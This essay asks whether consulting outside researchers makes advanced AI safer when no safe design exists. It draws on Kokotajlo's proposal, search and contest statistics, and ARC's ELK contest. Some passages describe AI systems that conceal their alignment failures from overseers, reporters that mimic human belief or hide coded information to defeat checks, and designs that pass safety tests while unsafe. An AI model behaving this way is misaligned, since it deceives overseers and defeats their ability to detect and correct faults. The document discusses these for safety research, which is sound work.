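# Does consulting many outside researchers make advanced AI safer when no safe design is known?

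## The question and the argument for asking outsiders

External consultation in artificial intelligence (AI) development means asking people outside a project for ideas, criticism or judgement on its unfinished work. A project might ask a handful of experts to read one document, or let thousands of researchers experiment on an unreleased model. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether this makes advanced AI safer. Supporters expect outsiders to catch what a small staff misses and to propose designs the staff did not think of. Critics answer that sensitive work will leak and that a growing number of contributors will make the project less focused on safety. The disagreement is sharpest when a project is building systems more capable than people and nobody has a design known to be safe.

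### Building without a known safe route

A frontier AI project is a company or government programme that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Several of these projects aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. Some also aim for superintelligence, which would be far better than the best people.

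Alignment is the work of making such a system pursue what its makers intend, including in situations its training never covered. This is difficult partly because engineers do not write a model's goals down anywhere. Training adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, until the model scores well, and any goals or constraints it ends up with are a by-product. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), compares this with rocketry. SpaceX can simulate a launch using well-understood laws of physics and decades of measurements, yet its Starship rockets still blow up, and engineers then correct the simulation and try again. No comparable laws connect a neural network's training to the goals it ends up with, and methods for identifying those goals in a trained network are at an early stage.

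A project has no known safe route when nobody has a design that informed people accept as safe. Such a design may exist without anyone having found it, or there may be none, at least for the kind of system the project aims to build by its target date. People inside the project may be unable to tell which is true. "Not solved yet" can also describe a different situation, in which somebody already has a design that informed people would accept as safe and only the engineering is left.

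An older Anthropic statement, which Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes, put the difficulty of building safe advanced AI anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Staff at the laboratories seem no closer to agreement. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, a Romanian summary of reporting that Axios based on more than twenty sources in November 2026, describes some researchers who think the technical problems soluble in the end and others who want their employers to stop training ever smarter models for good. (Wanting to stop is not quite the same as believing that no safe design exists, but it does suggest little faith in finding one in time.)

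The developers do not claim to have the answer. "We have not solved alignment," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune in September 2026, adding that he believed no lab had. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he gets nervous at rumours that people think they have solved it well enough to keep training because their model is a "nice guy". According to IANS's *Sam Altman backs call for slower AI development*, he also said in the interview that he did not think the field could push much further on capabilities without more progress on alignment and on the ability to understand what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the same month that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, according to MyJoyOnline.

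By the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had written that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on capability limits, which would loosen as safety methods improve. In their post, they do not say where the first limit should be set or who would check compliance.

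Such statements come from interested parties. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asks what the companies stand to gain from their warnings, and a firm that hopes to shape the coming rules has a reason to sound alarmed. Self-interest is less able to explain why a firm would admit that it lacks a solution, since that gives critics an argument for stopping the firm altogether. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science that advances by putting systems into use, because theory alone will not predict every problem, so OpenAI does not expect to work out the answer beforehand either.

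### What outsiders contribute, and how much they see

Design input is an outside contribution that proposes what to build or how to train it. For example, an outside group might devise a training method that keeps a model's readable reasoning (the step-by-step text it writes before it answers) informative enough for people to inspect, and give that method to the project. In outside review, outsiders check an existing design or a safety case for errors. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

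Evaluation and audit can both leave a system's design unchanged. An evaluator measures what a model does or could do, for instance whether it can break into computer networks. An auditor checks whether the project manages its risks properly. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government-run AGI project gives auditing to one body and estimating the probability of catastrophe to another. A project could pass every audit while building the wrong thing, and evaluation makes the next system safer only when a bad result leads the engineers to change something.

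The organisations that do these jobs differ too. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) lists outsiders who might make good use of a laboratory's best models. He includes METR, Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute among those who evaluate risk, and Redwood, FAR.AI and Truthful AI among those who develop techniques for the laboratories to adopt.

Consultation also varies in circulation, meaning how many people see the work and how much of it each person sees. In the narrowest case, a project shows a document to a few named reviewers. An embedded evaluator sees more because he or she works inside the company with access to its internal systems or staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that AI companies install permanent third-party reviewers of this kind, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026).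 Monitored access is much wider and lets thousands of researchers question and test a model through the company's servers without giving them the weights they would need to run it themselves. Full publication is the widest form of circulation. Goertzel's *Transparent AGI* (2016) defends that sort of openness against readers alarmed at the thought of the general public having AGI designs and code.

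Nardo thinks that giving existing outside groups the same models as insiders might be worth more than a tenfold increase in their staff, because public models will probably lag the best internal ones by three to six months. If AI does a growing share of research, this lag could come to mean a 2- to 60-fold difference in how much AI speeds up the work. These forecasts are rather wide. A reader commenting on the post distinguishes using a model to speed up research from studying the model itself, which requires deeper access, such as the ability to retrain it or look at its internal workings.

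### From "more eyes" to ten thousand researchers

The argument for asking outsiders goes back to a 2011 dispute on LessWrong, an internet forum where AI risk is a major topic. The opening post, *Self-improving AGI*, predicted that the public would never consent to a self-improving AI and recommended a "semi-covert" international effort, loosely modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would understate what it was building. The post hardly discussed design, but one commenter replied with an argument about engineering. Almost all code contains mistakes, the commenter argued, and fewer remain when more people can look at it, which is why cryptographers assume that an unpublished system is insecure. If the first AGI might take control of everything, having fewer people read its code makes a disastrous mistake more likely.

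The same commenter also imagined three teams working in secret, each of which finds an insight that is enough to produce an AGI that seems benign but is not. Combining the insights might have produced something better, but no team knows what the others know. A team that learns that some line of research is dangerous also cannot easily warn the others. The commenter's earlier remark about mistakes supports outside review of code that has already been written. The three-team example supports outside input on design, though the commenter gave no case in which this had happened.

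Defenders of closed projects fear that, if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing the science helps someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a message that Willison (2024) quotes. Defenders of closed projects also fear a race that the least careful competitor wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have made a broader case for closure.

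Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, used to share the fear of a race, and his 2025 essay is now the fullest statement of the case for outsiders. He guessed at the time that frontier capabilities were typically announced three to nine months after they first existed. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer, because they will fear public backlash and will not want to spur their competitors. He also expects them to need fewer people, since the AI will do much of the research. A few dozen staff would then have to align the newest systems and find out whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and US executive branch officials would read the reports and decide which worries to dismiss.

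He compares an AGI project to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. He expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

The danger comes from alignment failures that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them, which Kokotajlo separates from failures that do not. Staff can find and repair ordinary failures, but a single failure of the concealing type could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its makers and holds wide permissions. He thinks the most likely result of secret development is a misaligned AGI that the people in charge believe to be aligned. One design decision he imagines them facing is whether to retrain the system under a scheme that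 would probably let them monitor its high-level thoughts. The arguments against are that retraining would take a lot of time and money and yield a less powerful system, that the scheme might not work, and that the system's thoughts are probably fine anyway. A small group in a hurry would probably decide not to retrain.

He therefore wants companies to commit to giving at least ten thousand outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model still in internal use, so that they can probe the models for faults and do alignment research. The researchers would not have access to the weights. Companies would also publish a safety case, keep it up to date, take public comment on it and let employees criticise it without prior approval. He expects these measures to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

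That multiplier is an estimate of effort, and a head count gives a similar figure. If "a few dozen" means 25 to 60 people, ten thousand outsiders are roughly 170 to 400 times as many. For safety to improve in proportion, an hour of an outsider's work would have to contribute as much to safety as an hour of an insider's, and Kokotajlo offers no evidence on that. He would also have the outsiders analyse safety cases, study the models for signs of misalignment and use the latest models to advance alignment research. Only the last of these is likely to yield design input directly, so the figure reflects outside review more than the search for a better design.

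He changed his mind mostly because he reconsidered the downsides of openness and the politics around it. He had thought that openness would set off an intense race, and that someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power would win it. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening in any case. He had also pictured openness too simply, and now favours a compromise between releasing everything and hiding everything. And he had underrated the danger of a tiny group holding unprecedented power, even a well-meaning one. (A reader of the essay's LessWrong copy doubts that publicity would help there, since power would end up with the developers or the president regardless. That objection is about who governs, and doesn't affect the question about designs.) He did not report any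 new evidence that outsiders find better designs, and he says he is not confident in the argument.

### The argument in six premises

Put step by step, and confined to the question of safer designs, the case for external consultation runs like this:

1. A safer design may exist that the insiders lack.
2. Outsiders can supply part of it.
3. The project can tell good proposals from bad ones.
4. The project will act on the good ones.
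5. The gain exceeds the cost of leakage, which is sensitive information reaching people the project did not mean to have it.
6. What remains of the gain exceeds the cost of dilution, which is the loss of attention to, or clarity about, the central safety problem as more people and aims come in.

The argument depends on premises 1 to 4 all holding, so it can be weak even if each premise is plausible. For illustration, if each had a 70 per cent chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the chance of all four holding would be only about 24 per cent. Showing that outsiders have good ideas is therefore not enough to establish the conclusion.

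Premise 1 fails if there is no safe design to find. Consultation might still be useful if it convinced the project of this and the project then stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse asks the leaders of her imagined government project to keep open the option of stopping. On premise 2, a reader replying to Nardo argues that when safety work matters most, most safety researchers, weighted by the quality of their work, will be outside the leading company, at other companies or at none. But a project can also widen its own search, so outsiders need to bring something that more internal teams would not. Hastings-Woodhouse, for example, recommends a separate internal team for each line of safety research, since nobody knows which will succeed.

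Premise 3 looks to me... 

the hardest of the four to secure, because the condition that makes outside help attractive also makes it hard to use. If nobody can reliably measure whether a system is aligned, nobody can easily rank ten thousand suggestions for aligning it, and a proposal that merely hides a fault may look as good as one that removes it. On premise 4, Kokotajlo concedes that the same tiny group of biased people would still make the decisions. He hopes only that a wider range of voices would inform them.

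The downsides in premises 5 and 6 begin when the work circulates, whether or not anyone sends back a useful proposal. They also may not grow at the same rate as the benefit, since the thousandth reader may contribute much less than the tenth but can leak just as much.

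## When more searchers find a better answer

A simple model of search shows how quickly extra contributors lose value. In the model, each proposal for a safe design is a random draw from a range of qualities, and the project picks the best one. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, call the benefit of extra draws the "parallel path effect". Each new searcher may try an approach nobody else has tried, and a sponsor who needs one good answer does not mind how many others are bad.

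### The best of many draws

Suppose the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 proposals then has an expected quality of about 1.5, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. With 10,000 proposals, one for each researcher Kokotajlo would admit, the expected best is about 3.9. The tenth proposal raises the expected best by roughly 0.05, and the thousandth by roughly 0.0003.

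All these figures are multiples of the spread in proposal quality. When engineers know how to do a job, competent proposals are much alike, so the best of 100 is only slightly better than the average. Proposals may range from useless to excellent when nobody knows a safe design. If that makes the spread five times as wide, going from 10 proposals to 100 adds almost 5 units of quality instead of 1. The lack of a known safe design therefore strengthens the case for asking more people, although each further tenfold increase still adds less than the one before.

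If a design is either safe enough or not, the chance of finding a safe one may be a better measure than the expected quality of the best one. If "safe enough" means four standard deviations above the average, a level that about one proposal in 32,000 reaches, then a thousand proposals have a 3 per cent chance of including a safe one, and ten thousand have a 27 per cent chance. Ten times as many searchers bring almost nine times the chance of success, so returns hardly fall while success remains unlikely. This is a better argument for ten thousand researchers than a head count is, but it relies on the far end of a curve whose shape is only assumed. It also requires that a safe enough design be possible, because otherwise the chance is zero however many people search.

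Outsiders may also make worse proposals on average, since they lack the project's data and its unreleased models. If their average is one standard deviation below the insiders' average, the best of 100 outside proposals would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the insiders' average, roughly as good as the best of 10 inside proposals.

### Shared reading and a noisy judge

The model so far assumes that proposals are independent, but proposals from people who have read the same papers are correlated. Let *r* be the correlation between the qualities of any two proposals. A share *r* of the variance (the square of the spread) then comes from ideas that all the proposals rest on, which make them do well or badly together. Adding proposals cannot improve this common part. It helps only with the rest, which has a spread of √(1 − *r*), so the gain from searching is multiplied by that factor.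 With *r* at 0.8, the best of a thousand proposals has an expected quality of 1.45, slightly less than the best of ten independent ones.

A project's own teams share an employer and a set of working assumptions, so their proposals probably resemble one another. A few outsiders who think differently could therefore help more than many who think like those teams. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* describes earlier findings that groups can do better on complex tasks when their members are less closely connected. A project might therefore collect proposals before letting the proposers read each other's work.

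The project also has to recognise the best proposal (premise 3). Suppose its judges score each proposal at its true quality plus a random error, and the errors have the same spread as quality. Because the variances add, the scores have √2, or about 1.41, times the spread of quality, and the top score among 100 proposals is about 3.5. On average, half of that is quality and half is error. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.8, or 0.71 of the 2.5 that a perfect judge would have found. If the errors have three times the spread of quality, that fraction drops to about 0.32.

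When both problems occur together, the loss is worse than multiplying the two factors would suggest, because shared ideas shrink the real differences between proposals but leave the judges' errors as large as before. The table uses *r* = 0.8 and errors as large as the original spread, both chosen only for illustration.

| Proposals | Independent, perfect judge | Shared ideas, perfect judge | Independent, noisy judge | Shared ideas, noisy judge |
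|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 1.77 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.72 | 2.72 | 0.70 |

Ten thousand proposals in the last column yield less than half as much as ten proposals in the first. A project described by the last column would gain far more from better judges than from more proposals.

Even so, the noisy judge in this model never makes things worse on average, because picking the proposal with the top score still beats picking one at random. The danger is easier to see when the project uses a pass mark and builds something that passes. Suppose all 200 proposals are unsafe and the test independently has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly passing each one. The chance that it rejects all of them is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 98 per cent. On average, four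 will pass. With ten proposals, the chance of at least one passing would be about 18 per cent.

Even if a safe design is added to the 200 unsafe ones and is certain to pass the test, a project that chooses at random among the designs that pass will pick the safe one only about a quarter of the time. To keep the chance of any false pass among the 200 below 5 per cent, the test could wrongly pass no more than about one unsafe design in 3,900.

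The 98 per cent figure assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. If a single blind spot causes all of them, the unsafe designs all pass or all fail, and the chance that at least one passes could be as low as 2 per cent. A second test that is also wrong 2 per cent of the time would cut the 98 per cent to about 8 per cent, but only if it does not share the first test's blind spots. However, proposers who know the test will shape their proposals to pass it, which is likely to raise the error rate.

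### Contests and broadcast problems

Boudreau and colleagues tested the draws model on 9,661 programming contests, covering 645 problems, that the company TopCoder ran between 2001 and 2007. TopCoder divided several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes, and scored the programs automatically. Rooms differed in size partly because some people registered but did not show up. This let the researchers compare smaller and larger rooms working on the same problem, after adjusting for the entrants' skill.

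Each extra rival lowered a room's average score by about 5 points, against a mean of 283. The researchers think this is because people try less hard when they are less likely to win. The top score fell by only 0.9 points per rival, a change too small to distinguish from zero. This is apparently because each extra rival added another chance at a high score, which made up for most of the lost effort.

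TopCoder sorted its problems into 16 knowledge domains. Each extra rival lowered the top score by about 5.5 points on problems in a single domain, but raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined domains. Single-domain problems could usually be solved by a standard method. In one, contestants had to work out how far a stack of overlapping playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82 per cent of the 264 answers were correct. Multi-domain problems were less predictable. A basketball puzzle combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a program that passed.

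This fits the model's prediction that extra searchers help most when nobody knows which approach will work. But the gain is small. If each extra rival adds the same amount, five more raise the top score by 11 points, or about 3.5 per cent of the average top score. Nearly all the rooms held 15 to 20 people, so the results are a poor guide to the effect of going from a few dozen searchers to ten thousand.

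The loss of effort may not apply to AI safety either. Researchers who study a model out of curiosity, or because a university pays them to, do not lose their reward when someone else joins. Even for contests, the theory is disputed. Korpeoglu (2015) argues in a dissertation that more entrants raise the expected performance of the runner-up, so anyone who hopes to win has to work harder. By this analysis, open entry is the best choice more often than earlier theorists thought.

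The problems in Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, are more like those of a stuck AI project. Firms' own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of them, sometimes for years, before the firms posted them on InnoCentive, a website that offers cash prizes for solutions. The 166 problems came from 26 firms and went out to as many as 80,000 scientists. The firms judged the answers without knowing who had sent them and declared 49 problems (29.5 per cent) solved.

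On average, 241 people read a problem in detail and about 10 submitted a solution. That makes roughly 1,640 submissions in total, or about 22 for each of the 75 winning ones. Solved problems attracted an average of 16.8 submissions and unsolved ones 7.0. The draws model predicts such a difference, but it could also arise because easier problems attract more entries and get solved more often.

Jeppesen and Lakhani also asked solvers how far the problem lay from their own field, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent. In one case, a firm's scientists could not understand the toxicological significance of a pathology they had observed, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her field.

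The average effect of distance is much weaker than such stories suggest. It comes from 320 survey responses, only 39 of them from winners, and it loses conventional statistical significance when the researchers leave out team submissions. People also chose which problems to enter, and scientists with nothing relevant to offer probably stayed away. The result therefore applies to people who are distant from a problem but have some reason to think they can solve it. The firms may also have favoured answers unlike their own failed attempts.

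Where the winning answers came from matters more for AI. Nearly three-quarters of winners said they had built partly or wholly on existing solutions, their own or others'. Broadcasting a problem seems to work well when somebody in another field already has most of the answer, as the crystallographer did. It is less clear that anyone outside AI has most of an alignment method. The 70 per cent of problems that stayed unsolved also suggest that broadcasting often fails even when the goal is clear.

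### Different thinkers or better ones

In the draws model, the project keeps one proposal and throws the rest away, but people can also improve on each other's work. Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) presents a well-known theorem about this. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and a single best one. A problem solver is a rule that starts at one solution and moves to another that is at least as good, until it gets stuck. In a team, each member starts where the last one stopped.

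The theorem needs three main assumptions. Every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution. For any solution short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can find a better one. And one solver is better on average than all the others. Under these conditions, a team drawn at random beats an equally large team of the best individual performers at some group sizes. The intuition is that the best performers tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, Page made clear that diversity here means different ways of representing and attacking a problem, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age.

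The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. In her counterexample, two of the four possible solutions are equally good. Solvers can move between those two for ever without reaching the best one, and this still satisfies the assumption about moving on. Ruling out ties repairs the proof.

Thompson illustrates the theorem with a die whose six faces each stand for a solver. Rolling the die 50 times will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six solvers, who together always find the best solution. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 results will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the single best solver, which all get stuck in the same place. The random team wins because, under the theorem's assumptions, it includes every solver in the pool while the other team includes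 only one. A project that consults twenty of the world's alignment researchers will not have the whole pool, and the theorem does not cover teams that lack part of it.

Thompson also reran Hong and Page's computer simulation, which does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Each solver searches 2,000 points for the one with the highest value, jumping ahead in three fixed step sizes between 1 and 20. Thompson confirmed that ten random solvers beat the ten best of the 6,840 possible solvers, but she doubted that diversity was the reason. Hong and Page counted two solvers as diverse when their lists of steps differed position by position. Teams that Thompson built to be as diverse as possible on this measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, which computer scientists had known for decades.

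Variety of methods could explain the random team's success after all, and Thompson's own printed examples support this. Her ten best solvers use only 10 different step sizes between them, and three of the ten have the same three steps in a different order. The ten random solvers she lists use 19 of the 20 possible steps. Two solvers with the same steps in a different order can count as completely different under the position-by-position measure, so a team with the top diversity rating may still have few distinct steps to work with. This explanation would preserve the intuition that top performers often resemble each other, but it wouldn't justify using the theorem as a rule for choosing people.

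Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models cannot reliably show whether or when it does. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier research, which tends to find that individual ability matters more for hard technical or mathematical problems. Designing a safe AI system is at least partly that kind of problem, so a project should probably look for people who are both very able and different from its staff.

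In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefit to combining people's tools, and explicitly not to the portfolio effect that the draws model describes. This affects how much a project has to share. It can collect independent proposals by publishing a description of the problem, but outsiders can't pick up where the staff got stuck unless they see the unfinished design. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, used simulations and experiments to compare solvers who work separately with solvers who build on each other's answers. Neither method was always better, and the outcome depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem. Showing outsiders more of the work therefore won't necessarily produce better designs, and it also risks leaks.

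### A solution to find and a way to recognise it

Hong and Page's solvers can evaluate any solution they reach instantly and without error. Thompson points out that checking all 2,000 points in the simulation would be simpler and certain to find the best one. Similarly, a project with a quick and reliable test of safety could generate thousands of candidate designs itself, perhaps with its own AI models, and would need outsiders' ideas less.

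TopCoder used automatic tests, and InnoCentive required firms to specify what would count as a solution before scientists began work. Jeppesen and Lakhani regard a clear criterion as essential to this kind of search. They cite the British Parliament's 1714 prize for finding longitude at sea, which defined success as a stated accuracy in degrees. Isaac Newton, who advised the prize board, insisted that only astronomy could solve the problem. The practical solution was a clock by John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, which a prize for the best astronomical method would have excluded.

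Nobody can yet write a criterion like that for a system more capable than its makers, because a system that conceals its faults could pass many of the same tests as a safe one. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group decisions, found that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where a right answer is hard to demonstrate. Cipher competitions and the ELK contest, a prize for alignment ideas, show that open calls can turn out very differently depending on what the judges can check.

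Faults are often easier to demonstrate than safety. After each TopCoder round, entrants could inspect their rivals' programs and submit an input they expected to break one. If the challenge succeeded, the challenger earned 50 points and the program's author lost the whole score for that problem. If it failed, the challenger lost 25 points. TopCoder then added each successful input to the tests that every other program had to pass. Outsiders who find faults this way improve the project's judgement as well as the design they examine, even if they have no better design of their own. A program that survived the challenges could still be wrong if nobody had thought of the input that would break it.

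## What open calls for designs have produced

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, offered prizes for a way to train an AI model to report honestly what it knows. The contest may still be the closest thing to an open call for a safe AI design. ARC's staff had found a flaw in every method they had thought of, so the contest is a fairly direct test of premise 2, that outsiders can supply part of a design the insiders lack.

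### The ELK contest

ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, an ARC board member who entered the contest, explains the problem using the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI controls traps that should stop a robber from taking the diamond, and its owners want to train it to say truthfully whether the robber succeeded. They check its answers against camera images, but the robber or the AI may have tampered with the cameras.

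ARC split the AI into two models, a predictor and a reporter. The predictor has learned to forecast what the cameras will show next. If a robber is about to put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of a camera, an accurate forecast depends on information about that screen, so the information should be somewhere in the predictor's internal state. The reporter takes this internal state as input and answers questions in words.

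People train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves, and two kinds of reporter would answer all of these correctly. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into words. The human simulator reports what a person watching the pictures would believe. Their answers differ only when the pictures mislead the person, and nobody can supply correct training answers for those cases. Contestants had to find a training method that reliably produces the direct translator.

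The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a proposal to survive every counterexample ARC had published so far. A counterexample describes a possible world in which the training method would produce a dishonest reporter. ARC's counterexamples could assume very unfavourable worlds, where translating the predictor's state might be enormously complicated while simulating a person took little computation, and where some kinds of tampering might be impossible to detect by any further action. ARC did not claim that such situations would arise in practice, but it wanted a method for which it could think of no counterexample.

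ARC paid $5,000 for a proposal that forced it to invent a new counterexample, so a proposal could win a prize without solving the problem. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered if the idea looked promising enough or if refuting it required a new idea.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest and paid out $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, it had received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 prize.

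ARC sorted the prize-winning proposals into six main families and published a counterexample to each.

| Idea | How a dishonest reporter could still do well |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | It hides useful information in details that people cannot check |
| Require answers to change little when the world changes little | A small change in the predictor's state can stand for a large change in the world, so the honest reporter may be the erratic one |
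| Penalise the reporter for reading many parts of the predictor | It may take fewer parts to work out what a person will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compression can keep only what a person would believe |
| Use the reporter to alter the predictor's state, then check whether its other answers stay plausible | It reads the alteration as a coded message and makes up answers to match |
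| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may start to represent the world in a wholly new way, and simulating a person may then be the easier next step |

The first idea was by far the most popular. A reporter that only repeats what people expect reveals little about the hidden facts, so its answers should be little use to another model. ARC objected that the reporter could pass information through its choice of words. Contestants responded by stripping out the wording or allowing only short answers, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then pointed out that there are always some facts observation can't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and that a reporter could encode information in invented answers about these facts. ARC awarded prizes to the proposals that got this far because defeating them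 required an extra pessimistic assumption.

ARC was unsure about some of its counterexamples. It did not know whether its counterexample to compression was computationally feasible, and it thought compression would make a dishonest reporter's job harder. These proposals may therefore work better than the counterexamples suggest, at least for systems less perverse than the ones ARC imagined.

The outsiders supplied a little that ARC lacked. Several submissions contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to ARC, and the number and quality of entries surprised it. But most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. ARC credits 28 individuals or teams across the six families, 16 of them under the first. Karnofsky appears under both the first and the third. Sam Marks, who received the largest award of the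 first round, is the only one credited under the second.

In the search model's terms, the proposals were highly correlated, likely in part because many contestants were already in the field, including Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, and Abram Demski of MIRI. ARC's instructions probably also made the proposals more alike. Entrants had to start from a long report of ARC's own strategies and the objections to them, and ARC told them it was most interested in methods that use a model's internal structure. A vaguer brief might have drawn stranger ideas, but ARC might have been able to judge few of them.

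Judging was still difficult. ARC admitted that it made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it had no time to correct mistakes. It warned that failing to win a prize did not consistently indicate a proposal's value.

None of the six families became the focus of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later work. Its next major paper, which ARC described as central to its approach to ELK, was about formalising the "presumption of independence", which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers still cited ELK as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise. The contest may have done more for recruitment. ARC had said that a major purpose was to help people understand its research well enough to contribute, and Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, later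 joined its staff.

### Paying for research instead of ideas

The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025, pays for research, whereas a prize for a written proposal pays for a few days of thought. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The project had £27 million available in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The £27 million comes to about £450,000 per funded project.

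That is a large sum for this field. When the fund announced its first £15 million, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

One of the three projects AISI describes in detail resembles a design for a safe system. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden aims. In another project, economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study how rules and incentives could keep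 AI systems under control. In the third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training produces.

These ideas look more varied than the ELK entries, as expected when a sponsor sets a broad topic and invites economists and physicists. As of mid-August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* listed no findings, so it doesn't show whether the ideas work, though six months is too short to expect many findings. A second round was due to open that summer, but by August the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

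The grants also differ from external consultation in that they do not give grantees access to a company's unfinished work. They support research outside the companies with computing credits and advice from AISI's staff. Any design the grantees produce still has to reach developers who want to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the fund, which gives them some reason to look at the results.

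In June 2026 several members of the AISI team that had run the fund announced that they were leaving to start a research non-profit, Resolution. Its founders write that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment theory has yet managed to affect how developers build deep-learning systems at the frontier. They also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. So they believe that the insiders are missing something, but also that outsiders have so far failed to supply it. (They hope to raise $100–150 million for a different kind of organisation, and have a reason to find the present ones wanting.)

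The founders' remedy is to bring 40 to 80 people into one organisation, many of them in the same building. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will get about six exchanges. The founders do not know of any approach highly likely to succeed by itself, and hope that several partial ones will fill each other's gaps. This is closer to Hong and Page's relay of problem solvers than to an open call, which suggests that the people with the most experience of running open calls did not think such calls were enough.

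Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution and formerly at AISI, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast about AI, that he hopes Resolution can show companies which training algorithms overcome a known obstacle. The evidence would be a proof or a small experiment, and the companies would try to reproduce the result in their own systems. Irving expects that Resolution won't be able to see much of those systems and that its algorithms will need tuning. Outsiders who work this way can suggest a direction, but the companies' own researchers would have to finish the design.

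### Human ideas beside automated ones

A project that wants more proposals can now get them from its own AI models. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment of this kind. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared such agents with human researchers.

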